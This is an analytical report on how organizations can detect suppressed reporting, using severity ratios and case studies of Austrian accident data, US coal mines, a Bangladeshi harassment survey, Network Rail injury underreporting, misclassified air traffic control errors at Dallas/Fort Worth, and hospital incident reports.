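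In any month, workers who had reported an accident in the past year were 0.15 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, an increase of about a fifth on the average of 0.75%. The researchers compared each worker with himself at other times, so the risk was not higher just because some workers are always more careless than others. But an injury may make a worker less productive for a while. The records contain no unreported accidents, so the researchers could not tell whether employers reacted to the report or to the injury.

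Only moderate accidents raised the risk of dismissal. Boone and colleagues suggest that the law protected workers after severe ones. In Austria, a worker who permanently loses at least half his capacity to work can gain disabled status, and the employer then needs a committee's consent to dismiss him. More than half of the severe accidents caused some permanent disability. Workers with severe injuries may therefore have had less to fear from reporting, and their injuries may also have been harder to hide.

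The researchers then looked at whether workers reported fewer accidents when their firm was dismissing more people. They measured dismissals as the share of a firm's staff who lost their jobs from one month to the next. When that share rose by one standard deviation, or 1.9 percentage points, workers became 2.1% less likely to report a moderate accident. The researchers found this pattern only when they compared workers or firms with their own past, and found no relation between dismissals and reports when they compared different workers at different firms.

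A fall of 2.1% would hardly change the severity mix. Severe accidents made up 6.1% of all reports, and if moderate reports fell by 2.1% while severe reports stayed the same, the severe share would rise to 6.2%. With about 9,000 reports a year, chance alone typically moves the share by about a quarter of a percentage point, more than twice the change from suppression. Even an analyst with records from more than a thousand firms would not notice this much suppression in a single year's severity mix.

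The data also don't establish that severe reports stayed the same. The relation between dismissals and severe reports was not statistically significant, but the best estimate was a fall of about 2.3%, as large as the fall in moderate reports. Severe accidents were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 3%. If severe reports did fall by 2.3%, the severe share would not have risen.

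This uncertainty matters because firms usually dismiss people when there is less work. If the remaining staff worked more slowly, they may have had fewer accidents of every kind. The researchers controlled for wages, age and experience, but not for hours or the pace of work. The Austrian data are therefore good evidence that workers had reason to worry about their jobs after an accident, but weaker evidence that this worry reduced reports of moderate accidents and not of severe ones. The figures on deaths from the 16 countries support that second point better.

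Boone and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not tell which level of reporting was right. Workers may report too few moderate accidents when dismissals are common, or too many when jobs are secure.

### Visible and invisible injuries in coal mines

Severe injuries are usually easier to see than minor ones, so the accident data do not show whether workers keep reporting them because they are severe or because others can see them. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, sorted injuries in a way that helps separate these two explanations. The study covers 2,635 underground American coal mines from 1993 to 2010, 355 of which had a union for at least part of that time.

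Morantz, with advice from a physician, defined traumatic injuries as all deaths plus any injuries that are at least moderately severe and readily visible, such as fractures, amputations, burns and cuts. The remaining injuries include strains from repeated movement, which a doctor often cannot confirm without relying on the miner's account. If miners without a union are more afraid to report injuries, the ones they leave unreported should be mainly nontraumatic.

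The table compares union mines with nonunion mines after adjustment for size, location, productivity, mining method and past safety record.

| Class of injury | Rate at union mines compared with nonunion mines |
|---|---|
| Nontraumatic | 35% higher |
| All injuries | 15% higher |
| Traumatic | 23% lower |
| Deaths | 65% lower |

Union mines compare better with non-union mines on injuries that are harder to hide. Someone who judged the mines by all reported injuries would have concluded that union mines were more dangerous, although their miners were much less likely to die. Morantz recounts that an earlier study, from 1984, made such a comparison of mines in Kentucky and Virginia. It found more injuries at union mines and suggested that union miners might be less motivated or that union rules might put the wrong people in some jobs.

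Traumatic injuries made up 42% of reports at nonunion mines and 30% at union mines. The severity test predicts this difference if nonunion miners are less willing to report injuries. But part of the difference would exist even with equal reporting if unions prevented traumatic injuries more effectively than strains. If unions instead reduced traumatic and nontraumatic injuries by the same 23%, union miners must have been about 1.8 times as likely as nonunion miners to report a nontraumatic injury.

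Other explanations are possible. Unions may encourage miners to claim for doubtful injuries, or to attribute more of their aches to work. Union miners were also older, with a median age of 51 in 2010 compared with 45.5 for other miners, and older miners may have more strained backs and worn joints.

Comparing the same mines before and after they gained or lost a union would remove some of these doubts. But only about 6% of the mines changed status, and more than half of those had a major disruption around the same time, such as a new owner or a sharp drop in production. Morantz therefore relied on comparisons between mines. The results fit the idea that fear stops miners from reporting injuries that others cannot see, but they do not show what happens when the same miners become more afraid.

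### Fewer complaints and more injuries

Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, studied Secure Communities, an American immigration enforcement programme that made workers more afraid as counties joined it. At workplaces with Hispanic workers, joining the programme substantially reduced complaints to government safety regulators, yet injuries rose. The researchers concluded that employers had probably put less effort into safety because their workers had become less willing to complain.

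The recorded injuries were an imperfect outside check on the complaints. If the same fear led some workers to hide their injuries too, the true increase in injuries was larger than the recorded one.

The finding also affects the severity test. If employers neglect safety once complaints stop, serious events will become more common as minor reports become rarer. Both changes raise the share of reports that are serious, so suppression that continues for years may be easier to detect than suppression that has just begun. The simplest examples of suppression leave this out because they assume that the number of events stays the same while reports disappear.

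The study is also relevant to reporter diversity because the lost complaints came from particular workplaces. In an earlier draft, Grittner and Johnson found that workers generally complained more often at more hazardous workplaces. But where a larger share of the workers were Hispanic, workers complained less often at more hazardous workplaces. A regulator who sends inspectors wherever complaints are most common would therefore tend to neglect the Hispanic workers in the greatest danger. Comparing each group of workplaces with its own past would reveal the fall in complaints, but the regulator would still need the injury figures to know that the workplaces had not become safer.

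### Harassment reports that nobody can trace

The studies of accidents and complaints all depend on events that changed more than how difficult or risky it was to report. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with an experiment at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Outside working hours, interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers from two of its factories and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly varied how the interviewers asked, so the groups should have experienced the same amount of harassment on average, and any difference in their answers should come from the survey method.

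About half of the workers answered directly, and the system recorded their answers unchanged. For the others, the researchers used what they call hard garbling, a method of Chassang and Zehnder in which the system itself changes some "no" answers to "yes".

1. The interviewer explained the method and checked that the worker understood it.
2. The interviewer read out a list of acts, for example hitting, slapping and tripping, and the worker answered "yes" if the supervisor had done any of them.
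3. The system recorded every "yes" as a "yes". It had also selected two of every ten workers in advance, and recorded a "yes" for them whatever they answered.
4. The researchers subtracted the expected number of artificial complaints to estimate how many workers had really answered "yes".

Suppose that 77 of 1,000 workers say that their supervisor sexually harassed them. The system changes about 185 of the other 923 answers into complaints, so it records about 262 complaints. If someone obtains the records and finds a complaint next to a worker's name, there is only a 29% chance that the worker complained, compared with 100% if the survey had used direct questions. The interviewer still hears the true answer, so the method protects workers against leaked records but not against a dishonest interviewer.

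The researchers fixed the number of selected workers because harassment reports are rare and random errors could easily obscure them. If the system had made a separate random choice for each of the 1,000 workers, the number of changed answers would have varied, and the estimate of 7.7% would typically have been wrong by about 1.5 percentage points. Selecting exactly 200 workers reduces this error to about 0.4 points, according to the researchers' formula.

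The researchers also tested two other ways to make workers feel safer. Some interviewers first chatted with the worker about family and hobbies, either briefly or for longer. Others left out the questions about the worker's production team and supervisor. In all, they compared nine combinations of the three methods.

### The gravest answers were missing most often

Garbling greatly increased reporting. For each kind of harassment, the table shows the share of workers who reported it in the comparison group, which answered directly and received no other protection, and the share implied by the estimated effect of garbling. The last column divides the first share by the second. This ratio is the highest plausible probability that a victim reports harassment when asked directly, because some victims may have kept silent even with garbling.

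| Kind of harassment | Direct questions | With garbling | Increase | Highest reporting probability under direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 14.4% | 45% | 69% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 6.6% | 271% | 27% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.9% | 290% | 26% |

Sexual and physical harassment together made up 25% of all "yes" answers under direct questioning and 46% with garbling. When people felt safer, they reported more of everything, and a larger share of what they reported was serious. If these workers had first answered with garbling and then lost that protection, the serious share would have dropped from 46% to 25%, and an organization applying the usual severity test might have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

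The exact percentages are uncertain because few workers in the comparison group reported the more serious kinds. The rates of 1.8% and 1.5% correspond to about seven and six people. Across all nine groups, which include more workers, the share of more serious reports rose from 35% under direct questions to 50% with garbling, a smaller change in the same direction.

The result also calls for caution because all three rates rose by nearly the same amount, between 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points. A flaw in the method that added the same number of false complaints to each question would produce the same pattern, and would raise the share of grave complaints even if no victim had become more willing to report.

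Boudreau and colleagues excluded the interviews of one interviewer who had not followed the garbling procedure. About 9% of the workers questioned with garbling had misunderstood some part of it. When the researchers treated all of these workers' answers as "no", the three increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points, and the grave share would still have been about 44%.

They also asked everyone directly whether the supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbling groups were no more likely to answer "yes", so the explanation of garbling had not simply made them more willing to complain. But this question could not reveal a fault in the garbling itself, because the system did not garble the answers.

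False accusations are another possibility, since garbling also protects workers who lie. Workers who hoped to take a supervisor's job might have had a motive, but supervisors in these factories usually need about eight years of schooling, and the researchers found no consistent difference between workers above and below that level. They consider false complaints unlikely because victims of harassment face so much stigma. They are less sure why garbling worked. Workers may have understood the protection it gave, or the careful explanation may have reassured them. The researchers suggest testing this with a version that changes only one answer in a hundred. If workers reported just as much, reassurance would be the more likely explanation.

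### What the company could have seen

The company wanted to set up its own reporting system, and the survey gives some idea of what its existing complaint channels had missed. Of the workers who reported threats when asked directly, 43% said they had also told the company, compared with 52% for physical harassment and 68% for sexual harassment. By this measure, the company could have known of threats against 3.7% of its workers, physical harassment of 1.0% and sexual harassment of 1.9%. Based on the garbled answers from all groups, the true figures were at least 13.5%, 5.7% and 7.7%, respectively.

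The company would have received only about a quarter as many complaints as the garbled survey, but the graver kinds would have made up a similar share, about 44% compared with 50%. The severity mix would therefore have shown little sign that complaints were missing. This comparison assumes that workers who spoke up only because of garbling had not already complained to the company. The researchers could not ask them, because they did not know which recorded complaints were real.

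Fear also affected who reported. Garbling raised the share of men who reported threats by 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for women. It also seemed to have a larger effect on men's reports of sexual harassment, at 9 points compared with 4, but men made up only about a fifth of the workers surveyed, too few to be sure of that difference. An organization that expected mainly women to report sexual harassment could easily have overlooked the men who didn't report it.

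Leaving out the questions about team and supervisor had no clear effect. Reports of physical harassment rose by about 3 points, which was at most marginally significant, and reports of the other kinds hardly changed. Anonymity may still matter, because the interviewers had obtained the workers' telephone numbers from the company, so workers knew that someone could identify them even if nobody asked about their team. Friendly conversation had no clear effect either. Combining all three methods appeared to have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, but the evidence was significant only for threats.

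### Victims who seemed to be alone

Because most interviewers asked about teams, Boudreau and colleagues could use the garbled answers to estimate how harassment was spread over the factories' 112 production teams. The answers came from an average of seven workers per team. At least one of these workers reported threats in 72% of teams, sexual harassment in 40% and physical harassment in 25%.

Most of these victims were the only one among the workers questioned in their team. This was true in 83% of the teams where someone reported threats, 86% for physical harassment and 92% for sexual harassment. The researchers warn that an organization that acts only after two people accuse the same supervisor would miss most cases. In Lee and Suen's model, this kind of rule makes victims wait for one another.

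However, these figures exaggerate how isolated the victims were. The teams had 53 members on average, so the seven workers were a small sample. If 7.7% of a whole team had suffered sexual harassment, there would be about four victims, most of whom the survey would not have reached. The researchers also point out that the figures cover only victims who were willing to report with garbling.

If supervisors had harassed workers at the same rate in every team, and each worker's risk had been independent of the others', about 38% of the teams with a threatened worker should have had a second victim, as should 22% of those with a sexually harassed worker and 17% of those with a physically harassed worker. The actual estimates were lower, though all of them are rough, so there was no sign that a few supervisors caused most of the harm. Dismissing a handful of people would therefore not have solved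 the problem, and the company could not have expected complaints to come mainly from a few teams even if every victim had spoken.

### Events that reveal themselves

The accident studies and the harassment experiment concern events that come to light in different ways, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. When an accident puts a worker in hospital, doctors, colleagues and insurers learn of it, so the worker has little choice about whether to report it. Sexual harassment often leaves no such trace, and the organization may learn of it only if the victim reports it.

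Coworkers do sometimes see harassment. Boudreau and colleagues cite an earlier survey of Bangladeshi garment workers in which 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment and 1% said they had experienced it. For sexual harassment, the figures were 11% and zero. But witnesses face the same risk of retaliation as victims and usually have less to gain by reporting it.

The risks of reporting also differ. In Austria, a severe accident did not noticeably raise a worker's risk of dismissal, and the law protected many workers who had one. By contrast, VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) cites research finding that people who reported violence by a colleague later lost much of their employment and earnings for at least five years.

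A simple formula shows how visibility changes the severity test:

reporting probability = v + (1 − v) × r

Let v be the chance that an event comes to light whatever the people involved decide, and r the chance that they report an event that would not otherwise come to light. Fear lowers r but does not change v. Suppose an organization has 1,000 minor events and 50 serious ones each year, v is zero for minor events, and r starts at 40% for all events. Fear then lowers r for minor events to 20%, so minor reports fall from 400 to 200. The table shows what happens to serious reports.

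| Serious events | Serious reports | Serious share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 90% reveal themselves; r falls to 20% | 47 → 46 | 10.5% → 18.7% |
| None reveal themselves; r falls to 20% | 20 → 10 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| None reveal themselves; r falls to 10%, because people fear more for themselves | 20 → 5 | 4.8% → 2.4% |

The first row resembles accidents that put people in hospital, and the third resembles harassment. The same increase in fear of reporting minor events can make the serious share rise, stay the same or fall. The result depends on whether serious events come to light without a report and on how much more frightening they are to report.

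Severity alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reference category. Morantz counted many cuts as traumatic injuries because other people can see them, even though they heal quickly. A back strain is not in that class, even if it ends a miner's career. The severity test needs events that an organization would learn about from doctors, machines or outsiders even if every employee kept silent.

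## Two investigations of suppressed reports on railways and in air traffic control

Doctors see broken bones on a railway and radar records near-collisions between aircraft, so both are hard to hide and should make good reference categories. In Britain, a regulator compared reports of major and lesser injuries at Network Rail, which owns and runs the country's railway infrastructure, and found widespread underreporting. At an air traffic control centre in Texas, managers hid controllers' errors by recording them under other labels, and comparing serious with minor errors would probably have shown nothing wrong.

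### One lost-time injury for each major one

British employers must report major and lost-time workplace injuries under regulations called RIDDOR. Major injuries include broken legs, amputations and injuries that keep someone in hospital for more than 24 hours. A lost-time injury is a lesser one that leaves a worker unable to do the full range of normal duties for more than three days in a row. Employers do not have to report milder injuries to the authorities, though the railway industry records them in its own database.

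In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation raised concerns about Network Rail's figures. The company had reported about one lost-time injury for each major injury in 2009/10, although the injury pyramid suggested there should be two or more. Network Rail's chairman then asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board to investigate, and it reported in January 2011. The table shows the number of lost-time injuries per major injury after Network Rail had checked its records and corrected the errors it found. Most of the people injured in Maintenance were Network Rail's own staff, while most of those injured in Infrastructure Projects worked for contractors.

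| Year | Maintenance | Infrastructure Projects | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 24 weeks of 2010/11 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 (these two only) |

The last row covers the months after Network Rail had explained the reporting rules again to its staff and contractors.

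The ratio varied across other industries, so they provided no single benchmark. Between 2005/06 and 2008/09, it was about 2 for construction employees and about 3.4 in mining, quarrying and utilities. Among London Underground's track and signalling staff, it was 31 in one year and 5 the next. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also believes that employers in most industries report too few of their less serious injuries, so even the steadier ratios are probably too low.

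### From a ratio to 500 missing reports

RSSB multiplied major injuries by its assumed ratio of 3 and subtracted the recorded lost-time injuries. This gave about 480 missing reports in Infrastructure Projects over five years and 112 in Maintenance over the last two. The two functions had recorded 854 lost-time injuries in the five years. Using ratios between 2.7 and 3, RSSB estimated that 500 to 600 reports were missing, or 37% to 42% of the lost-time injuries the two functions should have reported. For the whole company, it estimated 27% to 34%, and Network Rail (2011) gave the upper figure in its public statement.

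These ranges are too narrow. RSSB's figures imply that Infrastructure Projects had about 46 major injuries a year, or 230 in five years, so changing the assumed ratio by one point changes the estimated number of missing reports by about 230. With construction's ratio of 2, the estimate would be about 250 instead of 480. The lower end of RSSB's range, 2.7, comes from 24 weeks with roughly 30 major injuries, and chance alone could easily move such a ratio by half a point.

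Later figures also suggest that one ratio did not fit both functions. Arup's *AO/022 Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk Report* (2012), an audit for the company and its regulator, found 4.5 lost-time injuries per major injury in Maintenance but only 1.6 in Infrastructure Projects over roughly the first seven months of 2011/12. If 1.6 was the true ratio for projects, about 160 reports had been missing there. But contractors may still have been underreporting in 2011/12, in which case the true ratio was higher.

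The evidence that many reports were missing is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number. The ratio of 0.6 was far below that of any comparison industry, and it did not last once Network Rail drew attention to the rules.

### What changed after the new briefing

Network Rail's directors attributed the fall in lost-time injuries to better gloves and a ban on using Stanley knives to strip cables. These measures could prevent many cuts without preventing broken legs, so they would lower the ratio even if everyone reported honestly. But in the summer of 2010, the ratio in Infrastructure Projects rose from 0.6 to 2.5 within months. Changes in reporting are a much better explanation for that rise, because nothing suggests that Network Rail withdrew the measures then.

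Lost-time injuries rose even though staff and contractors reported fewer non-major injuries in total. In 24 weeks of 2009/10, they reported 835 non-major injuries, of which 32 (3.8%) counted as lost-time injuries. In the same weeks of 2010/11, they reported 801, of which 82 (10.2%) counted as lost-time. If workers had begun to report injuries that they used to conceal, the total should have grown. Unless a real fall in injuries hid such an increase, the main change was that people classified more of the reported injuries correctly.

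The earlier figures also support this. At the start of 2005/06, Network Rail and its contractors recorded about 3 lost-time injuries and 14 milder ones for each major injury. By the end of 2009/10, they recorded about 1 lost-time injury and 18 milder ones. The total number of lesser injuries per major injury rose slightly, from 17 to 19, so comparing major injuries with all lesser ones would have shown no sign of suppression. The drop appeared only in the ratio of lost-time to major injuries, the two classes that the company had to report to the regulator and used to judge its managers and contractors.

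Reclassification, which means recording an event under a milder or different label so that it drops out of a count, would produce this result. For example, an injured worker might report a sprained ankle on the day, and nobody would later record that the worker could not do normal duties for a week.

### What the records could confirm

Network Rail also went back through five years of accident records for all its functions. This raised its count of lost-time injuries from the 964 in its internal safety reports to 1,040, and its count of major injuries from 448 to 523, increases of only 76 and 75. The company said it could not identify more because many records lacked detail and it could no longer follow up with the people involved. The 76 extra lost-time injuries are therefore a minimum, and the hundreds of others in RSSB's estimate depend on the assumed ratio.

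The 75 additional major injuries are a problem for the severity test, which relies on complete reporting of serious events. Correcting the records lowered the five-year ratio from 2.2 to 2.0, because they had omitted a larger share of major injuries than of the lost-time injuries that the company could identify. The correction also made the ratio's decline between 2005/06 and 2009/10 less steep, from 2.8 to 1.5 instead of from 3.1 to 1.2.

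The missing major injuries were mostly of the less obvious kinds, such as dislocated joints and "arc eye", a painful burn to the surface of the eye from welding. Network Rail had reported 11 of the 49 involving its own staff to the regulator as lost-time injuries and had recorded another 11 as not reportable. Recording a major injury as a lost-time one makes the ratio look healthier in two ways, since it removes a report from one side and adds one to the other. The legal definition of a major injury was therefore an imperfect reference category, because it included injuries that a manager could easily misjudge.

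Some reports went missing even though employers had recorded the events. In 2009, RSSB helped a group of railway contractors to compare eight companies' databases with the national one. Only a third of the 3,316 incidents in the companies' databases appeared in the national database, although most of the rest should have been there too. Arup's *AO/038* (2013) found closer agreement when it compared six contractors' injury reports with the regulator's records. Four contractors' reports matched, and the other two had reported more accidents than the records showed. Such checks can find reports that were lost after a contractor recorded the event, but not injuries that a contractor never recorded.

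### Fear, incentives and misunderstanding

RSSB held 81 interviews, some of them with groups of staff, and concluded that most of the underreporting was deliberate. Some staff chose not to report, some managers discouraged them, and some contractors had an unwritten policy against reporting injuries that the law required them to report. RSSB acknowledged that the interviewees were not a representative sample, so the interviews cannot show how much of the underreporting each cause explains. But a panel from the company, the regulator, the unions and the contractors recognized the findings.

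Network Rail began using accident rates to assess contractors in 2004/05. In 2006 it suspended Carillion, a large contractor, from bidding for new work, partly because of its accident rate. Some people in the industry believed that Carillion had suffered for reporting openly. The ratio in Infrastructure Projects was already low and roughly halved the following year. Workers on "zero-hours" contracts, which guarantee no work, did most of the contractors' jobs and feared that nobody would hire them again if they reported an accident. Contractors said that everyone near an accident might have to take a drug and alcohol test, and that zero-hours workers could wait up to ten days for the results without pay.

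The timing was different in maintenance, where the director introduced a league table in October 2007 that ranked 40 local units on safety. The ratio then fell from 2.9 to 1.5 in two years. A unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury, but it could also lose its certificate for 365 days without a reportable accident. For an average unit of 430 people in 2009/10, losing the certificate meant losing 4,300 points. Units in the bottom ten had to explain themselves to the director.

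Accidents affected the ranking less than many people thought. When Network Rail recalculated the 2009/10 table without them, no unit moved by more than nine places. About 40% of the average score came from safety tours by managers. Frontline staff told RSSB they believed reported accidents had the largest effect. Supervisors also had to travel to headquarters in London after a reportable accident in their team for what they regarded as a reprimand, though RSSB found that the meetings were apparently group discussions about safety in general.

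Misunderstanding also contributed, because many managers did not know that an injury counted as lost-time if the worker came back within three days but could only do light duties. The company was encouraging injured staff to return early on such duties, and its accident form recorded only the number of days absent. These injuries would have gone uncounted even if nobody had been afraid. Reporting recovered quickly after the new briefing, which fits this explanation well because a briefing can correct a misunderstanding faster than it can remove fear. But managers also knew by then that the regulator was watching, which may have made them less willing to bend the rules.

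The severity ratio therefore worked as a test for underreporting, but it could not show how much of the underreporting was suppression, because a supervisor could leave a lost-time injury in the wrong class out of either fear or confusion.

### Where the reports were missing

If suppression starts under particular managers, it should affect some places more than others. The table shows the share of non-major injuries that counted as lost-time in each of Network Rail's five regions before and after the briefing, with the number of lost-time injuries in brackets.

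| Region | 24 weeks of 2009/10 | Same weeks of 2010/11 |
|---|---|---|
| South East | 2.5% (6) | 6.6% (17) |
| London North Eastern | 4.5% (10) | 6.9% (14) |
| London North West | 2.6% (4) | 17.5% (29) |
| Scotland | 3.8% (4) | 13.3% (12) |
| Western | 7.0% (8) | 11.8% (10) |

The share rose everywhere, but London North West accounted for 25 of the 50 additional lost-time injuries. The increases in Western and London North Eastern were small enough to be due to chance.

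The effective number of reporting teams, calculated here for regions, would not have revealed this. It was 4.4 before the briefing and 4.3 afterwards, but it should have been lower before the briefing if missing reports had shown up as concentration. Instead, London North West went from a smaller share of the reports than most regions to the largest. The 2009/10 figures alone could not have shown that its four reports were too few, although its low share of lost-time injuries would have been a reason to look closer. South East had an equally low share, but far fewer reports turned out to be missing there.

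RSSB also set up a confidential line by telephone, text message and web form. Of the 36 people who responded, 31 believed injuries were underreported, but this proportion means little because RSSB had asked for examples of unreported injuries. The mix of respondents is more revealing, with at least 19 from Maintenance and only five, all managers, from contractors. Yet RSSB estimated that about 80% of the missing reports belonged to Infrastructure Projects, where contractors' staff suffered most of the injuries. The workers with the most to lose may have been as reluctant to use the confidential line as to report an injury.

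Another possible reason for their absence is that some line managers deliberately kept the notice about the confidential line from their staff, so many workers probably never heard of it. Either way, an investigator who looked for missing reports where most of the callers worked would have focused on the wrong part of the company.

### How directors read the falling rate

Network Rail's directors did not monitor the ratio of lost-time to major injuries, and their safety training did not cover it. They followed the accident frequency rate, which adds up deaths, major injuries and lost-time injuries per 100,000 hours worked. They believed their safety programmes had lowered this rate. The regulator had mentioned the changing ratio in its papers for 2007/08 and 2008/09 but did not ask for an explanation until April 2010. Members of RSSB's panel said directors and senior managers were more receptive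 to good news than to bad.

The company had also adopted a measure that gives more weight to serious injuries, counting a major injury as a tenth of a death and a lost-time injury as a two-hundredth. Such a measure is almost useless for detecting this kind of underreporting. RSSB calculated that correct reporting of lost-time injuries would have raised the 2009/10 figure by only about 5.5%.

RSSB did not think that executives' bonuses had been a significant cause, because lost-time injuries had little effect on the bonuses. It still recommended ending any link between accident figures and pay. Arup reported that by early 2012 Network Rail had ended that link, had removed accident targets at every level except the highest, and was regularly comparing its injury ratios with those of other industries. RSSB had also advised treating the ratio of 3 as a broad indicator, not a fixed standard. If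 the ratio were a target, a manager could meet it by recording more minor injuries as lost-time, or fewer serious ones as major.

### Controllers' errors recorded as pilots' errors

The approach control centre at Dallas/Fort Worth guides aircraft into and out of one of the world's busiest airports. Its controllers must normally keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, classifies a suspected breach as an operational error if a controller let two aircraft come much closer than that, a pilot deviation if the pilot caused the problem, or a non-event if the aircraft stayed far enough apart. The centre's own managers decided which label applied.

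Anne Whiteman, a controller at the airport, had complained that managers neither reported nor investigated serious errors. Investigators confirmed this and found that the practice had lasted seven years, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which receives complaints from federal whistleblowers. Supervisors had taken controllers' word for what happened instead of replaying the radar recordings. In 2005 the FAA promised that the centre would investigate every suspected error.

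The managers then investigated but often recorded the wrong result. After new complaints from Whiteman and two others, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (DOT) examined radar and voice recordings. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) identified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007 that managers had misclassified. Fifty-two were operational errors, and in the other 10 an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination. The managers had recorded 39 of the 62 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events.

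Some of these events were very dangerous. In February 2006, a controller cleared two airliners to land on neighbouring runways without making sure that one crew could see the other aircraft. The planes came within about two thirds of a mile of each other at the same altitude. The managers filed this as a pilot deviation.

The inspector general concluded that the misclassification was intentional. The centre had three radar sensors, whose measurements could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often ignored the sensor the controller had been using and chose one that showed a safe distance. They also closed cases on the grounds that the controller and pilot had coordinated, although the recordings showed that they had done so only after the aircraft came too close. FAA staff outside the centre had told the managers that some of the supposed pilot deviations were obvious controller errors.

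The investigators could not establish a motive and found no evidence that performance pay or instructions from senior FAA officials had played a part. Two managers said they believed their job was to find a way to avoid blaming controllers, but only within the rules. A low number of errors also helped the centre win a regional award for 2007. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel's Report Substantiates Cover-up of Operational Errors* (2008) records that the FAA later withdrew the award.

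### Why the severity mix did not help

The FAA graded operational errors by how close the aircraft came to each other, from category A, the most serious, to category C. It did not grade pilot deviations in the air, as the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) points out. Of the 52 errors that the Dallas managers misclassified, 3 belonged in category A and 12 in category B. These 15 were therefore left out of the count of serious errors, and nobody recorded their severity elsewhere.

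Suppose a centre has 100 operational errors in a year and 29 of them are serious, the same share as among the 52 at Dallas. If its managers relabel 52 errors, 15 of them serious, 48 errors remain on record, of which 14 are serious. The serious share is still 29%. The centre appears to have roughly halved both its serious and less serious errors, which is also what real improvement would look like. If the managers relabelled the most serious errors more often than the others, the record would look even better.

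At Network Rail, the mislabelled injuries left a visible gap because most major injuries stayed in the count. At Dallas, managers could remove both serious and minor errors. Radar had recorded the serious ones, so they could come to light without a report, but a reference category also needs a label that managers with a stake in the count cannot change. A death meets this condition better than a near-collision, because somebody has to decide who was at fault in a near-collision.

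The other signs of suppression would have been no more useful, because controllers often reported the events and the managers changed the classification afterwards. The number of people reporting, their willingness to give their names and the speed of their reports could all have stayed the same.

Including pilot deviations in the count would have captured the 39 of the 62 events that were reassigned from controllers to pilots, but not the 23 supposed non-events. The FAA also rejected the inspector general's recommendation that it grade pilot deviations by severity, saying that it treated every violation as serious and adjusted the punishment to fit. The inspector general estimated that a third of the 478 pilot deviations in fiscal year 2007 would have fallen into category A or B.

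### What exposed the managers

Two whistleblowers, Whiteman and an anonymous employee, pointed the investigators to 12 suspected errors, and recordings showed that managers had misclassified all of them. The investigators then examined hundreds of hours of other recordings and found 50 more cases. Don Craig, a retired controller, reported five incidents, but the investigators confirmed that managers had misclassified only one. They could not check another because the centre had already erased the radar data, as FAA rules allowed after 45 days, and they found no record that the other three had happened.

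The investigators looked for missing operational errors among events reported as pilot deviations, and comparing Dallas with other centres made an innocent explanation much less likely. Between March and July 2007, 8 of the 32 pilot deviations that Dallas reported (25%) should have counted as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at other approach control centres. If Dallas had made honest mistakes at the same rate as the other centres, it would have had about one such case.

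The FAA's supervision had missed all this. Its safety office had promised two years of unannounced visits but made the last one in June 2005. After that it sampled radar data remotely and asked the managers to assess themselves, and they reported "100% compliance". In March 2007, four months before the inspector general's investigation began, FAA auditors called the centre's review process "commendable". FAA inspectors responsible for pilots often accepted the centre's conclusion, especially when the airline took part in a voluntary safety programme. If that programme cleared the pilot, nobody asked whether the controller had been at fault. The FAA admitted to FlightGlobal that it had not properly carried out its earlier commitment. It removed the centre's manager and assistant manager, according to AIN's *Washington Report* (2008).

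The problem does not seem to have been widespread. In the 2009 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General examined 166 pilot deviations at 13 randomly chosen facilities and found one that should have been classified as an operational error. Among 206 other events, mostly ones that managers had judged harmless, it found two that should have counted as minor losses of separation. But approach control centres still relied on controllers to report their own errors. Unlike high-altitude centres, they had no automatic system that raised an alarm whenever two aircraft came too close.

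Until they had one, approach control centres had to review two hours of radar data each month. In the six months before the FAA tightened these reviews, the centres reported no operational errors from them. The FAA then stopped warning centres that headquarters would check their data, and began selecting some centres for checks more than once a year. In the next three months, the reviews turned up 10 operational errors and 3 lesser incidents.

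## Hospital incident reports, their severity and who files them

Hospitals, like approach control centres, rely heavily on staff to report their own errors, which can make a unit's error count hard to interpret. Amy Edmondson, a management researcher, discovered this by accident when she tested whether well-led hospital units made fewer drug errors (Edmondson, 1996, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*). She surveyed members of eight units about their nurse manager and how well they worked together, and compared the answers with each unit's rate of detected errors. These rates were higher in the units that rated their manager and themselves more highly.

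CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) describes a tenfold gap between hospital units, from one reported error in every 500 patient days to one in every 50. Edmondson concluded that the rate of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness to report may matter more.

With only eight units, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and a single unusual unit can produce one that large. Later findings are also mixed. The systematic review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* found six studies of medication errors, four of which linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors. Two of the six used incident reports, and in one of those, units with a better safety culture recorded fewer errors,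 the opposite of Edmondson's result.

Both results can be right, because a good manager may prevent errors and also encourage people to report them. If a manager prevents 30% of errors but raises the reporting probability from 40% to 60%, reports rise by 5%. If the reporting probability rises only to 50%, reports fall by about 12%.

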